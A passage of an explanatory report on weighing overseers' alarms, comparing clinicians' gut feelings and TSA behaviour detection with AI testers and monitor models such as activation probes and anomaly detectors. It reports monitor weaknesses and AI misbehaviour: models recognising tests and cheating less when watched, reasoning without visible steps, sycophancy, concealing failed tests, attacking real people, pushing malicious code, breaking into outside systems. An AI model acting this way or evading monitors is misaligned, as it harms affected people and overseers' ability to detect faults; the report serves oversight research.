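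The two teams were also predicting different outcomes. The Flemish researchers counted only confirmed serious infections, and 12 of their 21 cases were pneumonia. The English researchers counted any admission for a respiratory infection. Many of those children had bronchiolitis, viral wheeze or croup, and only 1% left hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia. A feeling that a child has something dangerous may not predict which children with a wheeze will need to be admitted.

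*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019) covers 162 children with fever in the emergency department of a children's hospital in Riga, Latvia, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. Doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong in 23 of those 46 children and in 19 of the other 116, a likelihood ratio of 3.1. Urbane and colleagues call this not significant, but their confidence interval of 1.9 to 5.1 excludes 1, so the feeling did carry some information. However, few of the correct alarms were unexplained. In 21 of the 23, the doctor had also ticked a recognised warning sign such as drowsiness or rapid breathing.

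The Riga doctors were better at recognising children who were fine. They recorded reassurance, an intuitive feeling that the illness would pass by itself, about 46 children, only two of whom had a serious infection. Reassurance was 8.8 times as common among children without a serious infection as among those with one, though this figure again depends on two children and the interval runs from 2.2 to 34.8. *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, the Spanish study of adult patients, found a corresponding ratio of only 1.9. The Spanish doctors felt reassured in 75% of consultations and the Riga doctors in under 30%, so the Riga doctors were probably harder to reassure.

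### Grading the worry

The strongest results come from hospital nurses. In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on four wards graded their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift and whenever it changed. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient for one shift). When a nurse recorded a 3 or 4, or recorded a 2 and asked for a clinician to come, three reviewers who did not know the grade read the patient's record. In 380 of these 492 events (77%), at least two reviewers agreed that the patient had been getting significantly worse.

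That 77% is the share of alarms that were right. It is not a hit rate, because the reviewers did not look for deterioration among patients nobody had worried about. The researchers did track transfers to intensive care for everyone. The likelihood ratio for a transfer within 24 hours was 17.8 for grades 3 and 4 together and 40.4 for grade 4 alone. (The paper's discussion section attaches the higher figure to both grades, which contradicts its own results.)

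These nurses could see the patients' vital signs and reason about them, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues say their design cannot separate reasoned judgement from intuition. The nurses also acted on their worry. When it rose to grade 4, they contacted a clinician in 98% of cases, and some of those calls presumably led to the transfers that the worry appeared to predict.

| Study | Base rate | How often experts raised the alarm | Alarms that were right | Likelihood ratio |
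|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Bruel and colleagues, children judged not seriously ill | 0.2% | 1.4% | 4% | 25.5 |
| Turnbull and colleagues, admission within 30 days | 0.9% | 20% | 2% | 1.9 |
| Urbane and colleagues, serious bacterial infection | 28% | 26% | 55% | 3.1 |
| *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, serious disease within two months | 4.6% | 22% | 12% | 2.8 |
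| Romero-Brufau and colleagues, grades 3 and 4, intensive care within a day | 0.15% | under 2% | 2.6% | 17.8 |

Alarms were stronger evidence when experts raised them rarely. When doctors felt alarm about one patient in four or five, their alarms had likelihood ratios of 2 or 3. When they felt it about one in 70, the ratio was above 25. The studies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive, but the nurses' grades show the same pattern within one group of people. Experts who raise alarms rarely also miss more cases. Of the six infections that the Flemish doctors' assessment missed, their gut feeling also missed four.

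The table also shows why a company should not judge a tester by the share of her alarms that are right. The Riga doctors' alarms were right more than ten times as often as the Flemish doctors', although the Riga doctors' likelihood ratio was an eighth as large. Their alarms were right more often because they worked in an emergency department where more than a quarter of the children in the study had a serious infection.

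For cancer, *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* pools four studies and reports an odds ratio of 4.24 (interval 2.26 to 7.94). The four results vary widely, but leaving out one Danish study raises the ratio to 5.43 and makes the rest consistent. The patients in that study were already on a referral pathway for vague but worrying symptoms, so they had been selected partly on suspicion. An odds ratio is larger than the likelihood ratio from the same data. The Spanish study's alarms, for example, had an odds ratio of 5.6 but a likelihood ratio of 2.8, so the cancer results are close to the low end of the table.

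These results may also be too favourable. In one of the four studies, from Norway, doctors investigated 89.5% of patients when they had a gut feeling about cancer and 30.6% when they did not. Doctors find more disease when they look for it, so this difference could make their gut feelings seem more accurate than they were. The same bias would affect a test of an AI tester's alarms if engineers searched hard for faults in the models she disliked and released the others without checking them further.

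### Whether experience helps

The medical evidence gives only partial support to a policy of trusting a company's most senior testers. In Flanders, the odds that a doctor had a gut feeling separate from the clinical assessment were 5% lower for each additional year since medical school, and senior doctors' feelings were no more accurate. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors have absorbed the relevant cues into their ordinary assessment. In England, experienced clinicians had the feeling more often, but again there was no sign that they were more accurate.

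In other results, more experienced clinicians did better. Reviewers confirmed 79% of the events flagged by nurses with more than a year in the job and 68% of those flagged by newer nurses. In Riga, certified paediatricians had a likelihood ratio of 4.9 and trainees 2.4, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. One Dutch study in the cancer review found that 43% of patients referred on a gut feeling had cancer if the doctor had more than 15 years' experience, against 26% for less experienced doctors. That share also rose with the patient's age, however. If the senior doctors had older patients, who get more cancer, their alarms would be right more often without any extra skill.

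Turnbull and colleagues plausibly suggest that the findings are mixed because experience improves intuition only when people get good feedback on their judgements. A ward nurse often learns within hours whether a patient she worried about got worse, but a family doctor who sends a coughing child home may never hear what happened.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein turned this idea into a general test in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had spent much of his career studying the skilled intuitions of people such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had largely worked on showing how often intuition fails. They set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. Both treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something the expert has stored in memory.

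On their account, recognition can be trusted under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that cues reliably go with particular outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that the two conditions are connected, since experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

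Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but who at first could not say how. Interviewers asked them about particular cases and identified a set of cues, some not yet in the medical literature. Experts who make long-term political forecasts meet neither condition. In a study that ran for years, they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

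People can also learn the wrong lesson from their environment. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted, which would have made his record look excellent.

We cannot tell from an expert's confidence which kind of environment she has learned in. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt he understood each candidate as well as before. A tester's certainty is therefore useful only after somebody has compared it with outcomes. Skill in one task is also a poor guide to skill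 in a related one. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging figures such as unpaid customer bills but bad at judging signs of fraud.

### Experts against formulas

A long line of research suggests that simple statistical formulas make more accurate forecasts than even good experts. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with those of formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Kahneman and Klein also cite a review from 2000 that covered 136 such comparisons, most of them in psychology and medicine. Formulas were more accurate in 63, clinicians in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65.

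Much of the formulas' advantage is consistency. People who see the same case twice often judge it differently, and a formula does not. In an experiment published in 1970, Lewis Goldberg built a separate formula to imitate each of 29 clinicians who were diagnosing patients from personality tests. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

Meehl's findings do not justify OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to trust its metrics over its testers. A formula needs a large body of similar cases, a reliable measure of the outcome and circumstances that do not change much. Meehl's clinicians lost to formulas that predicted the same outcome they were trying to predict, whereas OpenAI's favourable metrics did not measure sycophancy and so did not forecast it.

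Defenders of expert judgement also reply that a formula cannot use a fact nobody has entered. If it predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows he broke his leg this morning should overrule it. Kahneman and Klein accept that real experts can recognise when a case fits no familiar pattern, and that formulas need people to supervise them. Overrides have to be rare, though, because someone who overrules a formula every week brings back the inconsistency the formula was meant to remove.

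The Flemish gut feelings resemble overrides of this kind, since doctors had them against their own assessment in only 1.4% of cases. The English researchers, however, could not show that the feeling added anything to the recorded signs. Together, these results suggest that a company should let testers object to a model that has passed its evaluations, and should then measure how often those objections are right, separately from objections to models that had already failed an evaluation.

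### Behaviour detection at US airports

The US government ran an alarm system that met neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. *Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined a programme in which officers tried to identify dangerous passengers by their behaviour. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had spent about $900 million on it since 2007 and employed about 3,000 officers for it by 2012. They watched passengers in the security queue, usually for less than 30 seconds each, and added up points for signs of stress, fear or deception. They searched passengers with enough points and asked them some casual questions, and they referred those with even higher scores to a police officer.

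The officers could therefore give reasons for their alarms, but nobody had shown that the reasons were good. GAO reviewed four meta-analyses, covering more than 400 studies, in which people detected deception from behaviour about 54% of the time, the same as chance or slightly better. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that some of the signs were subjective. Officers' referral rates also varied, from 0 to 26 per 160 hours worked. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than the officer's experience, performance score or education did.

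At 49 airports over two years, officers referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening and passed about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365. The programme's purpose was to find people who intended to attack aircraft, but the grounds for arrest included outstanding warrants, false documents and drugs. TSA officials said that other agencies rarely, if ever, told them how an investigation ended, so an officer could do the job for years without learning whether anyone he stopped was dangerous.

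TSA's parent department had tried to validate the method in a 2011 study, which concluded that the officers were between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to find a high-risk passenger, depending on the measure. GAO rejected that conclusion for several reasons. The officers knew which passengers had been randomly selected and may have searched them less carefully. Random passengers also started with few or no points, so they were less likely to reach the threshold for a police referral, which was required for an arrest. At one airport, officers made up numbers instead of following the random selection procedure.

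The department disputed GAO's findings on both the study and the research literature. GAO concluded only that TSA had not shown the method to work, and did not rule out that it could.

### How AI testers compare

People who test AI models meet the two conditions only for some kinds of fault. They see few cases by medical standards. The Flemish doctors judged 3,369 children not to be seriously ill and missed six serious infections among them, while OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o by May 2025. Testers also see unreleased candidate versions, which helps them learn what is normal. But they learn less from these about which oddities matter, because a rejected version has no users to reveal its faults.

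OpenAI's testers learned within days that their unease in April 2025 was justified, because users noticed the flattery at once. But a coding agent that conceals failed tests only in long, unusual sessions might go undetected for months. In the meantime, a tester who had felt comfortable with the agent would count it as a success and become more confident in her judgement without good reason.

The next model may not resemble the last. When the change is small, as in an update to a familiar chatbot, a tester who knows the old version well can notice if the new one behaves differently, as nurses do with patients they know. She has much less to compare against when a model has a new training method or a new job, such as running software on its own for a day.

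Training can also turn a good cue into a bad one. If a company trains a model to win approval, as OpenAI did with users' thumbs-up clicks, the model may win the testers' approval too. A pleasant impression that used to accompany good models will then start to accompany flattering ones. Companies also fix the faults their testers notice, so the remaining faults are increasingly ones those testers miss. A tester's hit rate can therefore fall even though her skill has not changed.

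An alarm about the tone or manner of an updated chatbot therefore deserves the most trust, because the evidence appears in almost every conversation and users react quickly. An alarm about a rare or concealed fault deserves less, and a tester's feeling that no such fault exists deserves hardly any. This ranking is inferred from the conditions testers work under, so a company should check it against its own testers' results.

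### Building a tester's record

Real faults alone are too rare to test anyone. If 2% of updates are faulty and a tester sees one update a fortnight, she would need 38 years to encounter 20 faulty ones. A company can speed this up with *planted faults*, known defects that it puts before a tester to see whether she raises an alarm. It might train one copy of a model to flatter users slightly more and another to skip steps in long tasks, then mix them with sound copies.

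Suppose a tester judges 60 versions, 20 of them with a planted fault. She raises an alarm on 12 of the 20 faulty versions and 4 of the 40 sound ones. Her likelihood ratio is 6, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 16. Doubling the number of versions, with the same rates, would narrow the interval to between 3 and 12. A few months of testing can therefore show whether a tester is useful or just guessing, but not which of two similarly good testers is better.

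Planted faults come from the imagination of whoever plants them, so they show little about how well a tester would spot faults that nobody has thought of. A tester who knows that a third of the versions are faulty will also be quicker to suspect each one than she would be in ordinary work. It is better to slip a few planted faults into her normal workload unannounced, and also to log her judgements on real releases.

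The log should cover every version she tests, including those she likes, because the company cannot calculate a false-alarm rate from alarms alone. She should enter her judgement before she sees evaluation scores or user ratings, and the system should timestamp and lock each entry. The nurses studied by Romero-Brufau and colleagues returned 93% of the expected forms, which shows that busy people can keep this up.

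If she records a grade instead of just a yes or no, the company can see how well each grade predicts a serious fault and decide afterwards which grades should count as an alarm. If she gives probabilities, the company can also check whether they are accurate. About three in ten of the versions to which she gave a 30% chance of a serious fault should turn out to have one. If only one in ten does, she is overestimating the danger, and the company can correct for that as long as her bias is stable. "Unsure" should be a separate answer. The Flemish researchers merged it with "yes", so their published results don't show how predictive either answer was on its own.

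Before the first entry, the company should write down what will count as a serious fault and when it will check for one. The date affects the score. In the Spanish study, 12% of alarms had proved right after two months and 18% after six, because doctors had diagnosed more illnesses by then. The reviewers who decide whether a version was faulty should not know what the tester said about it. They should also search the versions she passed, or at least a random sample of them, as hard as those she flagged. Otherwise the company will repeat the mistake of the airport study, in which the two groups did not get the same scrutiny.

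The company should break down the results by type of fault. The most important results are those for versions that had already passed every other evaluation, because a tester who raises alarms only about models that were failing anyway may have a high likelihood ratio and still tell the company nothing new. She should see her results soon after each decision, since intuition needs quick feedback to improve, but she should not learn which planted faults are still in use. When the company moves her to a different kind of model, it should start a new record and give her first alarms there the same weight as a newcomer's.

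## Testing the unexplained alarms of monitor models

A company can show a monitor model more cases in an afternoon than a human tester sees in a career, so it can measure the monitor's hit rate and false-alarm rate far more precisely than the tester's. But those rates describe only the cases in the test. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

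### How a probe or a scoring model raises a flag

A language model processes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. To train one, engineers run harmful and harmless examples through the model and record the activations. Training then finds a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for harmful examples and low for harmless ones. The simplest version, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), averages the weighted sums over all the tokens in a request, converts the average to a score between 0 and 1, and flags the request if the score exceeds a cut-off.

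The flag comes without a reason because no step of this calculation produces one. A probe that scores every token can at least show where the trouble is. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated session in which a user told an AI agent to overwrite billing records, presenting this as routine clean-up. The probe's score crossed the cut-off at the request and again at the agent's reasoning and command. A reviewer would know which lines to read but would still have to work out what was wrong with them.

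A scoring model is a language model that reads the text of an interaction and outputs a number. Alfano and colleagues compared their probe with three scoring models, which rated each passage from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. A scoring model can also write out reasons, though those reasons may not be what produced the score. Probes take much less compute because they use activations the watched model has already computed. Companies therefore often run a probe on every interaction and send only the suspicious ones to a language model.

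### Measuring distance from normal behaviour

A probe of this kind needs examples of the fault it is supposed to catch, whereas *mechanistic anomaly detection* needs only examples of normal behaviour. It tests whether the model produced an output by its usual internal process. For example, a coding agent might report that all tests passed because it ran them, or because it has learned that such reports end the task. The model's activations may differ between these two cases even though the report is the same.

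Engineers first run the model on *trusted* examples, on which they are confident it behaved properly, and calculate the average of each activation and how the activations vary together. For each new output, they then measure how far its activations are from those averages, commonly using the *Mahalanobis distance*, which accounts for how much each activation normally varies and which ones normally move together. Finally, they set a cut-off, such as the distance that only 1% of a fresh batch of trusted examples exceed.

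Suppose a layer has only two activations, with a correlation *r* of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. If a new output puts them *a* and *b* standard deviations from their averages, the squared distance is (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²). When both are one standard deviation above average, the distance is 1.05, which is unremarkable. When one is a standard deviation above average and the other is one below, the distance is 3.16. If the trusted values follow a bell curve, only 1% of them lie further out than 3.03, so the detector flags this output. Neither activation is unusual by itself, and the detector reports only the distance of 3.16. Real layers have thousands of activations, which makes the distance even harder to interpret.

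Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, instead of measuring its activations. After each change, they record how well the model still predicts the trusted answers and its own answer to the new input. If the two answers depend on the same internal mechanisms, the same changes should improve or worsen both predictions. A low correlation between the two sets of results means that none of the trusted examples explains the new answer well, and the method flags it.

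### Results on planted faults

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of a group of "Alice-like" names, and by a faulty rule when it contained a "Bob-like" name. The questions covered subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. The anomaly detectors had easy Alice questions as trusted examples, and then had to pick out the Bob answers among harder questions with new names.

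Johnston and colleagues scored the detectors by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The best detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral but only 0.79 on Llama. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, average scores were all below 0.8 and many were close to chance. The best results came from detectors that could use unlabelled test cases as well as trusted cases. Detectors with only trusted cases, which are all a company has when a fault first appears, did somewhat worse. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful when little is at stake but probably need to improve before anyone relies on them when more is at stake.

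On Mistral, the best detector still scored 0.93 on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule gave the same answer. Nobody could have found those cases by checking answers, so the score is good evidence that activations can reveal something the output does not. However, the detector may have been responding to the Bob-like name rather than to the faulty rule. In an earlier version of the data, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every faulty one used Bob. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection got worse or failed to improve on every task but one, so part of the earlier success came from recognising the name.

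Keenan and colleagues tested their method on *backdoors*, which are hidden rules that someone plants in a model during training. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small checkerboard pattern in a photograph. Across seven kinds of backdoor and four image datasets, the method's average Defense Effectiveness Rating, a composite score, was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models with backdoors, its AUROC was consistently above 0.98. The evidence beyond backdoors is preliminary. For image models, it comes from tests on pictures altered to fool the model and pictures unlike those it was trained on.

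### Detectors in production

Several companies have published results for detectors built for live products. Most of these detectors look for users who want help with cyberattacks, not for faults in the model. Such requests are a favourable case for a detector because companies can collect or generate plenty of examples of them.

| Detector | Test cases | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
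|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues, selected probe | Short attacks and ordinary coding requests | 91% | 0.7% | about 130 |
| Same probe | Short attacks and harmless security questions | 91% | 6.7% | 14 |
| Same probe | Attacks and harmless security talk over several turns | 74% | 11.5% | 6 |
| Same probe | Very long prompts | 97% | 1.2% | 79 |
| Kramár and colleagues, simplest probe | Very long prompts | 0.9% | 0.5% | 1.7 |
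| Alfano and colleagues, looser cut-off | Single security requests | 79% | 5.7% | 14 |
| Alfano and colleagues, stricter cut-off | Single security requests | 68% | 2.0% | 34 |

The first two rows describe the same probe, cut-off and attacks, but the likelihood ratio falls from about 130 to 14 because the harmless cases in the second row resemble the harmful ones. A quoted false-alarm rate therefore means little unless the company also states which harmless cases it used. To test a detector of faulty model behaviour, the company should include plenty of odd but acceptable behaviour, since those cases will cause arguments later.

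The simplest probe caught 86% of short attacks but missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. It averages over all the tokens, so one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens barely changes the result. Engineers who tested only short prompts would not have discovered this failure. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average.

Alfano and colleagues, who work at Reflection AI, also tested their probe on long agent sessions. It flagged 93.1% of the harmful passages and 5.44% of the harmless sessions. These rates can't be combined into a likelihood ratio, because one is per passage and the other per session. With the same cut-off, the probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another dataset. The 93.1% may be too high, because a language model labelled the passages and the test left out those it didn't label decisively,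 which were probably the hardest. The probe also did worse on sessions from real deployment than on synthetic ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran a detector for requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on production traffic. The detector flagged 0.05% of the traffic, while Anthropic had reported a 0.38% refusal rate for its previous system. The 0.05% includes any correct flags, and because nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate cannot be much above that. The figure does not measure the hit rate, because nobody labelled the unflagged traffic.

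### Planted faults and real ones

Keenan and colleagues explain that researchers use backdoors because they cannot reliably obtain models that reason deceptively or abnormally on their own. A backdoor has a clear trigger and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. Their theory of why the method works depends on the rest of the behaviour staying unchanged. They argue that a hidden mechanism must use parts of the network that matter little to normal behaviour, since otherwise it would impair ordinary performance and standard tests would probably expose it.

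The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT sycophantic changed how it treated users in ordinary conversations, and flattery may well use many of the same internal mechanisms as politeness. If engineers had also taken their trusted examples from the faulty update, a detector would have learned to treat flattery as normal. Mechanistic anomaly detection is better suited to a model that usually behaves well but occasionally produces its output through a different mechanism.

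A company can make its tests more realistic by basing them on its own incidents. OpenAI did this in July 2026, after incidents led it to pause internal use of a new model that worked on long tasks. It found that progress on the tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. But such tests cover only failures that somebody has noticed. To estimate how well a detector would catch an unfamiliar kind of fault, engineers can leave one kind of planted fault out of its training, test the detector on that kind, and repeat this for each kind. The average hit rate on the omitted kinds is a better guide to how the detector will handle unfamiliar faults than its hit rate on the kinds it was trained on.

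### When the watched model changes

A probe is trained on the activations of one version of a model, and an update changes those activations. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how 16 updates to publicly available models affected probes. They set each probe's cut-off to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe or the cut-off. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

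AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of these comparisons. It depends only on whether harmful cases score higher than harmless ones, so it stays the same if an update raises every score by the same amount. But that increase pushes many harmless prompts over a fixed cut-off. A company that checks only AUROC after an update would conclude that its detector still works, even if the detector now raises 15 times as many false alarms.

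The repair takes little work. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the cut-off, which brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of their first phase. A company should do this before it interprets any flag from a new version. It also needs some labelled harmful examples to check the hit rate, which cannot be measured with harmless prompts.

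Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can also lose evidence when the model works without writing its steps down. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out any steps, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models had solved this way would take about 6 minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from these tests that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

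A monitor may also share the watched model's blind spots. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) point out in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. If the same user ratings shaped both models, the monitor may rate the watched model's flattery highly. A probe has a related weakness, since it can use only distinctions present in the watched model's activations. A different detection method may not help either. Johnston and colleagues found that when one detector did well on a task, the others usually did too. It is unclear how much detection is lost when the monitor and the watched model are related, but a company can measure this by running another developer's monitor on the same planted faults and comparing which ones each monitor misses.

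### When the watched model recognises a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) bases its warning on the institute's pre-release model tests. In one test, according to 凤凰网, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would elsewhere. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's attempt to measure the connection between test awareness and behaviour. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether this awareness made the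 behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

Some early evidence suggests that awareness of being tested can make a model's behaviour look much better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%). peralice spent only a couple of days on this, and the added sentence was unusually blunt. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with a real flaw, after almost never cheating in most of the purpose-built traps.

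Even organisations with access to the models can disagree about what good behaviour in a test means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI reached different conclusions about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in one set of tests because they were better trained or because they recognised the test.

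A model that recognises when it is being tested can distort a monitor's record in two ways. First, if the model behaves well because it recognises the test, engineers get few faulty cases for measuring the hit rate, and those few may be unusually crude. Second, the monitor may learn the wrong signal. If the faulty examples all come from artificial tests and the harmless ones from real traffic, a probe can score well by detecting that the model has recognised a test, much as Johnston and colleagues' detectors relied on the name Bob. Engineers can check for this by running the probe on artificial tests in which the model did nothing wrong. If it flags those about as often as the planted faults, it has learned to detect tests.

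A model can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A company should therefore not dismiss a monitor's alarm just because the model seemed to believe it was in a simulation.

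### One flag and a rise in the flag rate

Suppose a monitor checks 10 million conversations a day, 100 of which involve a serious fault. With a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it flags 90 faulty conversations and about 5,000 sound ones. The likelihood ratio is 1,800, far higher than any doctor or nurse achieved in the medical studies, yet only about 1 flag in 57 is correct. A single flag is a good reason to read that conversation, but it is very weak evidence that the whole product should be halted.

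A false alarm is more likely in a long session. If an agent takes 200 steps and a monitor has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, the monitor will flag about 18% of sound sessions. Alfano and colleagues therefore set their cut-off by the share of whole sessions flagged, since a single false alarm can interrupt a user's work.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how many flags a search can produce. After its models had broken into outside systems during tests, the company searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first scan flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. The first scan was a broad filter, so most of its flags were not mistaken accusations, but no team of people could have read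 them all.

A change in the flag rate is a different kind of evidence. In the example above, the monitor raises about 5,090 flags on a normal day, and if the flags are independent, chance would usually move that total by about 70. If a new version of the model goes live and the next day's total is 6,000, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the 910 extra flags. But one user can cause hundreds of related flags, so the company should compare the rise with the variation on earlier days.

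The rise still doesn't show that the new version is faulty. The number of faulty conversations may have grown from 100 to about 1,100, or the false-alarm rate may have risen from 0.05% to 0.059%, a much smaller shift than those Shire and Kim measured. Reviewers can usually tell which happened by reading 200 random flags. About 33 will be correct if faulty conversations caused the rise, and about 3 if the false-alarm rate did. Reviewers can also check by running the stored harmless prompts through the new version.

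A decision about a model version also needs a record that compares versions. The company should log the monitor's flag rate for each version on the same fixed set of tasks and note which versions later turned out to have a serious fault. The monitor has much less of an advantage over the human tester here. It may have judged a billion conversations, but if they come from only 12 versions, two of them faulty, they provide very little evidence of how well a rise in its flag rate predicts a faulty version.

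### What monitors and people each add

If engineers fix a monitor's settings, they can run it twice on the same transcript and get the same score. They can test it overnight on every planted fault they have and repeat the test after an update. Alfano and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 0.56% on coding sessions, with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points. A human tester's rates are far less certain even after she has judged 60 versions, and retesting her takes months.

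People are better at noticing faults that no detector was trained to find, as OpenAI's testers were with GPT-4o. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* summarises a study of pre-deployment audits in which automated agents alone missed subtle sabotage and people still had to read transcripts. Anomaly detectors are also meant to catch unfamiliar faults, but their results so far are too uneven to replace a person who knows the product.

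The two kinds of alarm therefore need different first responses. When a monitor's flag rate rises, engineers should check the cut-off and read a sample of the flags, which may take only a few hours. When an experienced tester says that a model feels wrong but no monitor has flagged anything, the lack of flags should count for little unless somebody has tested the monitors on the kind of fault she might be noticing.

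## Working out when a halt is worth its cost

An overseer's hit rate and false-alarm rate determine how far her alarm should raise a company's estimate of the chance that a system is faulty. Whether the company should then halt also depends on how likely a fault was before the alarm, how much harm it would do and what the halt would cost.

### From an alarm to a probability

The odds of a fault are the chance that there is one divided by the chance that there isn't. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. An alarm changes them as follows:

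odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

A hypothetical company reviews 1,000 releases, 1% of which have a serious fault. Its tester has a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, so her likelihood ratio is 20. After her alarm, the odds of a fault are 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. Counting releases gives the same answer. She raises an alarm on 4 of the 10 faulty releases and about 20 of the 990 sound ones, so 4 of her roughly 24 alarms are right.

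If only 0.1% of releases were faulty, a release flagged by the same tester would have about a 2% chance of being faulty. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that a low base rate also makes the false-alarm rate the limiting factor for software that detects break-ins to computer networks.

### The halting rule

A halt is worth its cost when

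*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability, given the alarm, that there is a fault, and *d* is the chance that the halt reveals the fault if there is one. *H* is the harm averted by finding it, and *C* is the cost of the halt, in the same units as *H*.

The rule includes *d* because a company that delays a launch, finds nothing and then releases a faulty model has only postponed the harm. Halting a product already in use also prevents harm while the halt lasts, which adds to the left-hand side. *H* is the difference between what would happen with and without the halt. If users would expose the fault within days and the company could then withdraw the release, as OpenAI did in April 2025, *H* covers little more than the harm done in those days. *C* is not multiplied by a probability because the company bears it whether or not there is a fault.

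In the example, *p* is 17%. If the halt is certain to find the fault, it is worthwhile when the harm averted is more than about six times the cost of the halt. If the halt finds the fault only half the time, the factor is about twelve, so a week's delay that costs $2 million must avert more than $24 million of harm. With a base rate of 0.1%, the factor is about 51 even if the halt is certain to find the fault.

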